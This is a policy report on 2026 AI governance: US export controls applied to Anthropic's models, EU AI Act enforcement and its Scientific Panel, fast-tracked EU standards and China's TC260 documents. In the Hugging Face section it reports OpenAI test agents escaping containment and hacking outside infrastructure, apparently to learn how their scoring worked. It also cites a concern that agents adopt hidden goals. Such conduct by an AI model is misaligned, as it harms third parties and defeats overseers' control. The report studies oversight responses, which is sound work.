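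Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted officials to use it under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong argument against treating every jailbreak as grounds for a ban, but it is weaker if, as the administration claimed, this jailbreak exposed abilities that other public models lacked.

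Critics also asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The Cato Institute argued that if other laboratories offered models with similar hacking abilities, they should have received letters too. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military use, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because Commerce's letter was private and gave no reasons.

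OpenAI also faced a restriction. The government asked it before launch to limit access to its GPT-5.6 models, so on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, whom Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described as vetted. The wider release followed in July. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order three days after launch, under threat of criminal penalties.

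### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. They wanted replies by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

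The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process, but cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817. The paragraph they cited, (b)(2)(B), requires the Secretary to consider restricted countries and likely users when deciding how strict a control should be, which raises the separate question of why Lutnick applied the same requirement to Canada as to China.

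Kessler answered some of the questions at the July hearing on his agency's budget. He confirmed that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

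By then service had been back for about two weeks. The hearing gave the clearest official account of how Commerce made the decision, but the technical evidence remained private.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the National Law Review. The Commerce Department, through the agency that houses CAISI, has only a consultative role.

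Trump also said that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the June letter amounted to the system he had disclaimed. The letter and his statement are probably legally compatible, because the statement concerned the executive order and did not remove powers Commerce already had. But they conflict as policy, since within two weeks of the statement Anthropic needed a licence for its models.

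The conflict arose partly because the classified tests were not due until August, so on 12 June officials had no agreed procedure for a jailbreak in a model already on sale. The episode also changed what "voluntary" means. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the executive order's route.

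Mayer Brown suggested a more open approach. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a temporary control under 0Y521, an existing category for newly identified items. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence, and the same test would apply to all of them. BIS could still act quickly, but it would have to commit publicly to a threshold that might soon be out of date.

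Instead, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of these measures concerns how Commerce uses is-informed letters. The signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

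Congress was considering a binding alternative, the FRONTIER Act, in late October 2026. The bill includes internal risk management and independent evaluation of advanced models. Commerce did not appear to have issued a general rule on access to such models by then, and Lutnick still reserved the right to restrict Anthropic again.

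## The EU Scientific Panel and urgent powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission can also act against a single developer's model, and the AI Act gives it a panel of independent scientists who can warn it about dangerous models. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, when it already had a serious case to deal with. On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in, which OpenAI soon traced to AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests.

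### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the Scientific Panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission adopted these rules in March 2025 but did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members had been in post for about six weeks when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

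The Commission chooses the experts from applicants to an open call. It can appoint up to 60, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Its list of members has 49 from these countries, one more than a full panel requires, and 11 from elsewhere, including Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members work in academia. They serve renewable two-year terms and have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

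During their term, panel members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interests, including those of close family, that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban does not cover past jobs or contracts held by a member's employer. Someone whose employer tests models for a developer would therefore not be automatically excluded, but would probably have to declare the connection.

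The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members, its chair and the rapporteur who leads each task. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the AI Office had made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, its Lead Scientific Adviser. The list of panel members also includes an Alessandro Abate. If he is the same person, he advises the office in two roles, which the independence rule allows because it concerns only companies. Close ties can help scientific advice reach officials quickly, but they make the panel a weaker check on those officials.

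### Access to a company's confidential information

Panel members who want documents from a developer have to ask the AI Office, because they cannot demand them themselves. The European Commission's regulation puts several conditions on the request.

A rapporteur has to make the request for information, with the backing of at least one third of the members, or 20 on a panel of 60. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to question the company, but the regulation does not require it to, even if all 60 members backed the request.

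If the company replies, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the material, and only for a limited time. There are normally two contributors. The AI Office can still withhold the material if it foresees a risk to data security. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board of member states on the requests it receives and its decisions, so governments can at least notice a pattern of refusals.

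These limits make leaks less likely, which matters when the documents describe how to get past a model's safeguards. But the panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert, and if three members have read the company's documents, at least 28 of those votes must come from members who have not. Those 28 would have to rely on the judgement of colleagues who have signed a declaration of confidentiality.

### How the panel issues a qualified alert

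A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 90* and the 2025 regulation together set out the procedure.

1. **Grounds.** The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. The second ground is useful if a developer has not told the Commission that its model belongs there.
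2. **Drafting.** Members can start work on an alert at any time without the Commission's permission. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies, researchers or other stakeholders. The finished alert must name the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and reasons.
3. **Vote.** A simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert, which means 31 out of 60.
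4. **Transmission.** The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure channel that the AI Office provides. It can later correct or withdraw the alert.
5. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks to assess the alert and decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
6. **Follow-up.** If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

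The third step requires a majority of all members, so not replying has the same effect as voting against. If 20 members were on holiday, 31 of the other 40 would have to agree, which is more than three-quarters. The panel can avoid this by adopting a silence procedure that counts a missing reply as consent. Drafting an alert can also be unpaid, because the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

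The AI Office therefore has to make a decision but does not have to act on the model. It does not have to explain why it closed an alert, although it must explain why it refused a request for information. The public may never hear of the alert either. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the regulation does not list alerts among the documents to be published.

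An alert is still useful when the Commission already knows about a danger. It makes the AI Office decide within a set time, and it gives three panel members a formal role if the office goes ahead.

### From an information request to a recall

The Commission can use its powers with or without an alert. Under Article 91 it can require a provider to supply documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. These requests are formal and legally binding, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each one must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act lets the Commission choose the deadline, so it can set a short one in an urgent case.

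Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the company's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft procedural rules, companies might have to provide access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it.

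Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not attach that condition to restricting or recalling a model, so its wording would allow the Commission to take a model off the market without evaluating it first. The Commission would still have to show that this was necessary and appropriate, which would be hard without evaluation results.

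| Step | AI Board | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Receives notice | Can ask for one, but has no right to give its view first |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Must have a chance to give its view first | No right to give its view first, though members may do the testing |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Receives notice | No right to give its view first |
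| Any of these after a qualified alert | Receives notice before the Commission acts | Three members advise the Commission |

The Board's right to notice comes from Article 90, which covers alerts, so the AI Office could argue that it does not owe the Board this notice when it acts on its own initiative.

Consulting the Board before an evaluation could also cause some delay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March. Article 92 does not require a meeting, so the AI Office could ask for the Board's views in writing.

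### Acting before the company can reply

The Commission must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure against it. Article 94 of the AI Act borrows this protection from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission can skip this step if health, safety or another public interest makes the measure too urgent to wait. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its own decision. Neither the panel nor the Board has a set role in that review.

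The Commission's draft rules on evaluations and fines also included an explicit emergency power. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that the Commission could have ordered interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there was an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety or another public-interest reason. It could have kept a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider had broken the law.

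It is unclear whether the final regulation kept this power. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers access to models, the selection of experts, the opening and closing of proceedings, companies' written replies and limitation periods. It does not mention interim measures, but a short summary could easily omit a single paragraph. If the power is in the final text, a provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a new way to ban a model. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly.

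The European Commission's final regulation uses the EU's general 1971 rules for calculating time limits. Neither the AI Act nor the 2025 regulation sets a deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation or decide on a recall. The two-week limits apply only to the AI Office's first response to the panel.

### The Hugging Face attack and the reach of the Act

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models when agents running on them escaped from the closed test environment. (An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions on its own.) From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying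 to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Some lawyers doubted that the AI Act covered the incident, arguing that it applies to models already on the market and not to those still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presented the Act's reach as an open question.

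The Commission has some support in Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A provider could reply that Article 55 binds it only once the model is on the market. The official's reading would also, awkwardly, give the Commission authority over a test only after the test had gone wrong.

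Hannes Bastians and the panel member Maarten Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but may not require companies to report future ones. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. Reporting matters more for an urgent procedure than the size of any fine, since neither the AI Office nor the panel can respond to an escape that nobody has reported.

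### The Commission's response

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 31 July | Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed them | 15 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 17 |
| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first information requests | 44 |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting | 85 |
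| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about specific incidents | 113 |
| 23 November | The panel discusses what its first work should cover | 130 |

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had told them about their incidents before going public, and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

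The Commission sent the requests on 29 August, 27 days after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright requests alone at more than 30, but that was probably the total, since Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa news agency report, said the Commission had confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies altogether. Virkkunen did not name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients until October, when she also mentioned Chinese firms without identifying them.

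The safety requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models after release. These are general compliance questions that the AI Office might have sent in August even without the attack. The office also sent the companies advisory guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. This is a difficult scientific subject, so the panel could usefully have commented on the guidance, but Virkkunen did not say whether it had.

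### What the panel advised

Virkkunen called the special meeting of 9 October. According to Punto Informatico, she told the experts about agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The agenda also covered how well people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

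The panel's known advice was on what to ask AI companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that after 9 October the panel contributed to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk noted that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This topic had been on the agenda in October, which suggests that the experts influenced the questions.

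The AI Office's questions about external evaluation and monitoring match the August requests, which went out 41 days before the special meeting. The Commission credits the panel only with the later requests, although Punto Informatico says the AI Office was following the panel's advice when it asked those questions.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert. The Commission mentioned none in its accounts of the panel's October and November meetings, and there is no published opinion from the panel on the incident. The Commission also did not say whether 20 members had formally backed a request for information. If the experts only suggested questions informally, they may have no right to see the answers.

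The panel could not have issued a formal alert in July, because Article 90 began to apply only on 2 August. If it had issued one on Monday 3 August, the AI Office would have had to decide by 17 August, unless it asked for more information. The AI Office sent its first requests twelve days after that deadline. Members may have thought an alert pointless because the Commission already knew about the attack, and they would have had to show that an attack on an American company posed a risk at EU level. Still, the AI Office took 28 days after the special meeting to send its questions about specific incidents, twice as long as it would have had to answer an alert.

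A separate panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly had set up, published its own assessment on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU panel. The UN experts had an easier task in one respect, because they were writing for the public and did not have to advise on a case against a company.

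EU panel members also spoke out individually. Moës, head of the research organisation The Future Society, and Adam Gleave, head of the research group FAR AI, spoke at a conference in New York on 25 September. They said the world had avoided a major catastrophe either by chance or because the models were pursuing very specific objectives, according to El Cronista's *UN*. The Commission could therefore easily learn that some of its experts were worried, but it had no agreed view from the panel as a whole.

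### Whether Europe was slow

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the attack with "silence". Soares (2026) reported the remark on 30 July in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a day before officials described their contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had been quiet in public but had not ignored the incident, and it had no power to compel answers until 2 August.

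That defence works for July but less well for the autumn. On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Virkkunen as saying that the Commission still had no overall picture of the incidents, even though the companies had filed reports. It had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. That is a good reason for incomplete reports, but it is also a reason to ask specific questions early, and the AI Office waited until November to ask them.

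The main reasons to think the Commission was well equipped are its legal powers to demand information, test models and restrict them, and its access to 60 specialists. It had fewer people of its own to do the work. 72news.ru's *Евросоюз ужесточил контроль за безопасностью искусственного интеллекта*, citing Politico, said the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff and that some members of the European Parliament were worried about this. The figure is second-hand, but a shortage of staff would help explain why the AI Office began with written questions.

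Moving more slowly also had some justification. OpenAI moved to contain its agents on 20 July, so an emergency restriction two weeks later might have added little protection. Like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, a hasty order could have come with few published facts and disputed legal authority. But these concerns apply much less to sending a list of questions or convening the panel, since neither would have forced a company to withdraw anything. The panel had already held its first meeting by 31 July, and the Commission could have reconvened it online in August.

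Several news reports called the information requests an investigation, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that such requests always come first and that the Commission could still open investigations. The Future Society, Moës's organisation, joined others in an open letter urging EU leaders to support the full range of measures, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare. The independence rule does not stop a panel member's organisation from campaigning, but such campaigning may change how the Commission's critics and the companies read the panel's advice.

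Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". By late November, nearly four months in, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond requests for information.

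## Shortened procedures for technical standards

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as hiring or policing tools, to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how companies should test for these qualities. Technical standards provide this safety guidance by specifying, for example, which risks to look for, which records to keep and when to test again. In most fast-track procedures, experts comment on a text that officials have written. Experts on a standards committee write the text themselves, so shortening the procedure can affect their own work as well as the checks on it.

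### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It gains legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system built to the standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements the standard covers, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. An authority can still challenge the system, but must show what is wrong with it.

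Companies may use a method other than the standard, but they must then make their own case that it satisfies the AI Act. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) noted the resulting tension between usually voluntary standards and the mandatory Act. As with the Commission's guidelines, most companies will still find it safer to follow the standard.

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), both private bodies, are writing the AI standards. Their members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, brings together experts from companies, universities and campaign groups.

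The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee had hoped to do in two years what normally takes three to five, according to a CEN-CENELEC presentation. The work was delayed partly because the subject is complex, agreement takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before, according to slides in a Council of the EU working paper. In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards bodies had said the work would run into 2026. In June, the Commission nevertheless updated its request with a deadline of August 2025, which the committee also missed.

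### The exceptional measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted a package of measures to speed up the drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the package "exceptional and temporary" and gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for publication. The update also described the new drafting arrangements, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) set out the rule on skipping the final vote.

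| Stage | Ordinary sequence | Exceptional measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Working groups write the text and seek consensus | A small group of already active experts finishes six of the most delayed drafts |
| Working group review | The working group settles the draft | The working group receives the six drafts for information and final comments |
| Public Enquiry | National members vote, and stakeholders can comment | No change |
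| Response to comments | The committee deals with comments before the final vote | If there is no final vote, comments wait for the next version |
| Formal Vote | National members vote on the finished text | Not needed if the Enquiry vote is positive |
| Legal effect | The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it | No change |

If a patients' group pointed out during the Enquiry that a test for bias gives unreliable results for rare diseases, the committee would ordinarily have to consider the comment before the Formal Vote. Under the exceptional measures, CEN and CENELEC could publish the faulty test if enough national members had voted for the draft. They said JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication, but they did not set a deadline for finishing it.

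On 30 September, the boards had also stopped registering new AI projects that were not part of the Commission's request. ETUC reported that the pause would last until the working groups had dealt with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards.

### The dispute over consensus

By 23 October, several key participants in writing the standards had spoken out against the measures, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CMS reported that committee members had warned of weaker consensus and "serious unintended consequences", and that some drafters thought the process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

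Consensus in standards work requires a committee to try to resolve serious objections, even though not everyone has to agree. A small group can finish sooner partly because fewer people are present to object. CMS said the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These subjects involve choices about whose interests matter as well as technical questions. For example, engineers can measure how much more often a hiring tool rejects older applicants than younger ones, but measurement alone cannot settle how large a difference is acceptable.

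CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that the public Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a good answer to the complaint that a few experts could impose a text on everyone else, because national members can still vote it down. It is a weaker answer for someone who supports most of a draft but wants one error corrected. If a national member votes yes and attaches a comment, CEN and CENELEC may publish the text without acting on the comment, so a member with a serious concern has more reason to vote no.

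The small drafting group also had practical advantages. Experts already working on the drafts knew the subject and the drafting rules, while a large committee with many newcomers had been missing its deadlines. According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 took the objections into account in an implementation plan. The working groups could still comment before the Enquiry, when changes are easier to make.

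Outsiders have trouble judging how well this worked. The Commission told campaigners that it could not release JTC 21's minutes to the general public because of data protection and copyright. The campaigners' complaint had led the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, to open an inquiry in the summer of 2025. She asked whether the Commission had reviewed the unfinished standards and how it would handle any faults in them. In a later letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said that the Commission's reply of 12 February 2026 had clarified several aspects of its oversight.

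The European Ombudsman still asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve the transparency of the standards bodies' work, according to her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission. They came more than a year after the October package, so any improvement would be too late for many early drafting decisions.

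### The first standard and the time saved

CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the requested standards, EN 18286, on quality management. It sets out how a company should organise its work so that its AI systems comply with the Act. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes the contents of the 2025 draft, which covered design, testing, suppliers, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

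| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees the draft unanimously |
| 22 January 2026 | The public Enquiry closes |
| 11 June 2026 | The vote on formal approval closes |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect |

This standard apparently did not use the main shortcut, since the catalogue lists a formal approval vote. It had also reached the end of drafting when the boards met, so it did not need the small group. The consumer organisation ANEC and its experts took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The only finished standard is therefore poor evidence about the quality of texts made under the exceptional measures.

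The Enquiry closed 140 days before the formal approval vote did. A draft that went straight from a positive Enquiry to publication could save most of that time, although staff would still need some of it to prepare the text. The small drafting groups might save more time, but no finished standard yet shows how much.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described the published standard in July as the first harmonised standard for the Act, but companies gained the presumption of conformity only in October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The standards bodies control only part of the timetable, and skipping their vote does not shorten the Commission's assessment.

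European Parliament Research reported that the other standards, including those on risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity, were still in development on 21 October 2026. Companies cannot get the full benefit of EN 18286 without them, because a quality management system organises technical work that the other standards are meant to specify. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 referred readers to a risk management standard that was then only a working draft.

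Even with the exceptional measures, the boards aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, after the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August. Five weeks after the boards met, the Commission proposed postponing the duties, partly because the standards were late. The European Union adopted the change in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

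Skipping the Formal Vote could still give companies more time to adapt, even though the postponement gave them and drafters sixteen extra months for the listed uses. EN 18286 took exactly a year from the working group's agreement to legal effect. If another draft moved at the same speed and its working group approved it on 2 December 2026, it would gain legal effect on the day the duties begin, and companies would have no time to apply it. Skipping the Formal Vote could save the 140 days that passed between the two votes on EN 18286. The draft would then gain legal effect in mid-July 2027, giving companies about four and a half months to adapt.

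So far, legislators have relieved the pressure by postponing the duties, and no published standard shows that the October measures saved time. The measures could still help if the remaining drafts pass the Enquiry soon and without major objections. But if an Enquiry reveals a serious problem, the extra months would be better spent correcting it.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write technical requirements itself, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail to produce adequate standards. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would under a harmonised standard. A company that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

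The Commission can use the fallback only if it has first asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that does not comply with the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no published reference to a harmonised standard for the same requirements, and none expected "within a reasonable period".

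The missed deadlines of 2025 would satisfy the part of the test about late delivery, but the Commission would struggle to argue that no standard is coming within a "reasonable period" while JTC 21 expects to publish its drafts soon. The postponement of the high-risk duties also makes a longer wait easier to defend. The Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would consider common specifications to replace deficient standards, but the Commission does not appear to have issued any.

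European Parliament Research found that, by October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, so it could not yet meet the first condition. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

While drafting common specifications, the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum, the Act's stakeholder committee, but does not have to follow its advice. Article 41 does not specify whether members must see a complete draft, the technical evidence behind it or the comments that JTC 21 received, and it sets no minimum time for a reply. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats on the forum, so they would be advising on a replacement for their own work. They would know where the earlier draft had problems, but they would also have an interest in keeping the task.

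The Scientific Panel has no set role under Article 41. Member states vote on the specifications before the specifications apply. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications or the parts that overlap. The fallback replaces a committee of technical experts with officials and a consultation, and is not necessarily quick. It would be most useful if JTC 21 were deadlocked over one issue, because the Commission could settle that issue and leave the rest to the committee.

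### China's technical documents and practice guides

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, can publish technical requirements more quickly by issuing technical documents and practice guides in its own name, without waiting for the state's standards administration, which handles national standards. These documents and guides do not create legal duties by themselves.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, binding since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, but do not set detailed pass marks. The TC260 committee used a technical document to fill this gap. It published draft requirements on 11 October 2023, took comments for two weeks, and issued the final text, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*,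 on 29 February 2024.

The document, TC260-003, lists 31 risks in five groups. They range from discrimination and privacy violations to content that threatens state power, so "security" here includes political censorship. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of sampled harmless ones.

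Departing from TC260-003 did not by itself break the law, but a company that wanted to open a chatbot to the Chinese public had a strong reason to treat its criteria as compulsory. Under the document, providers were to assess their services against the criteria and submit the results with their filings, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, could accept or reject. The regulator reported that providers had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

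TC260 then followed the slower procedure, publishing a draft national standard on 23 May 2024 and allowing 60 days for comments. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, appeared on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November, twenty months after the technical document. It is still recommended rather than mandatory. It kept the 31 risks and appears to have dropped a rule that providers building on another company's model had to use one already filed with the authorities. Two companion standards, on training data and data labelling, took effect the same day.

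This sequence let the committee learn from the use of the technical document before it completed the national standard. However, the longer comment period came after companies had designed tests around the earlier text, so they had some reason to prefer small changes. The revision may have been limited because the original criteria worked well or because replacing them had become expensive.

JTC 21's drafts have no comparable role in the EU, because a company gets no presumption of conformity from an unfinished standard. That protects companies from some early mistakes, whereas in China an error in TC260-003 could have affected a company's filing from the first day. But it also leaves EU companies without an official technical benchmark for longer.

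Practice guides can also lead to compulsory requirements. In August 2023, TC260 issued one on how to label content made by generative AI. A mandatory national standard on the same subject, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside binding labelling rules. Companies that had followed the guide had about two years of practice before labelling became a legal duty, though they still had to adjust to the final text.

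## What expert committees see when time is short

An expert committee can judge only the material it receives, and a regulator in a hurry may send it very little. Experts on a standards committee write the text themselves, but most other advisers work from whatever officials send them, and the officials often have no duty to reply.

### Four arrangements for urgent advice

| Arrangement | What members usually receive | Must the regulator answer their advice? |
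|---|---|---|
| The regulator bypasses the committee | Nothing before the decision | There is no advice to answer |
| The committee advises on a shortened timetable | A briefing and selected evidence, sometimes a draft; secret or company-confidential data only in closed session or for a few members | Usually not |
| The committee reviews the decision afterwards | The final text, the published reasons and early evidence of the effects; confidential data only if the regulator or company supplies it | Only if a law says so |
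| The regulator and the committee agree a protocol in advance | Test methods and thresholds beforehand, then the results as they arrive | Yes, if the protocol sets a duty to reply |

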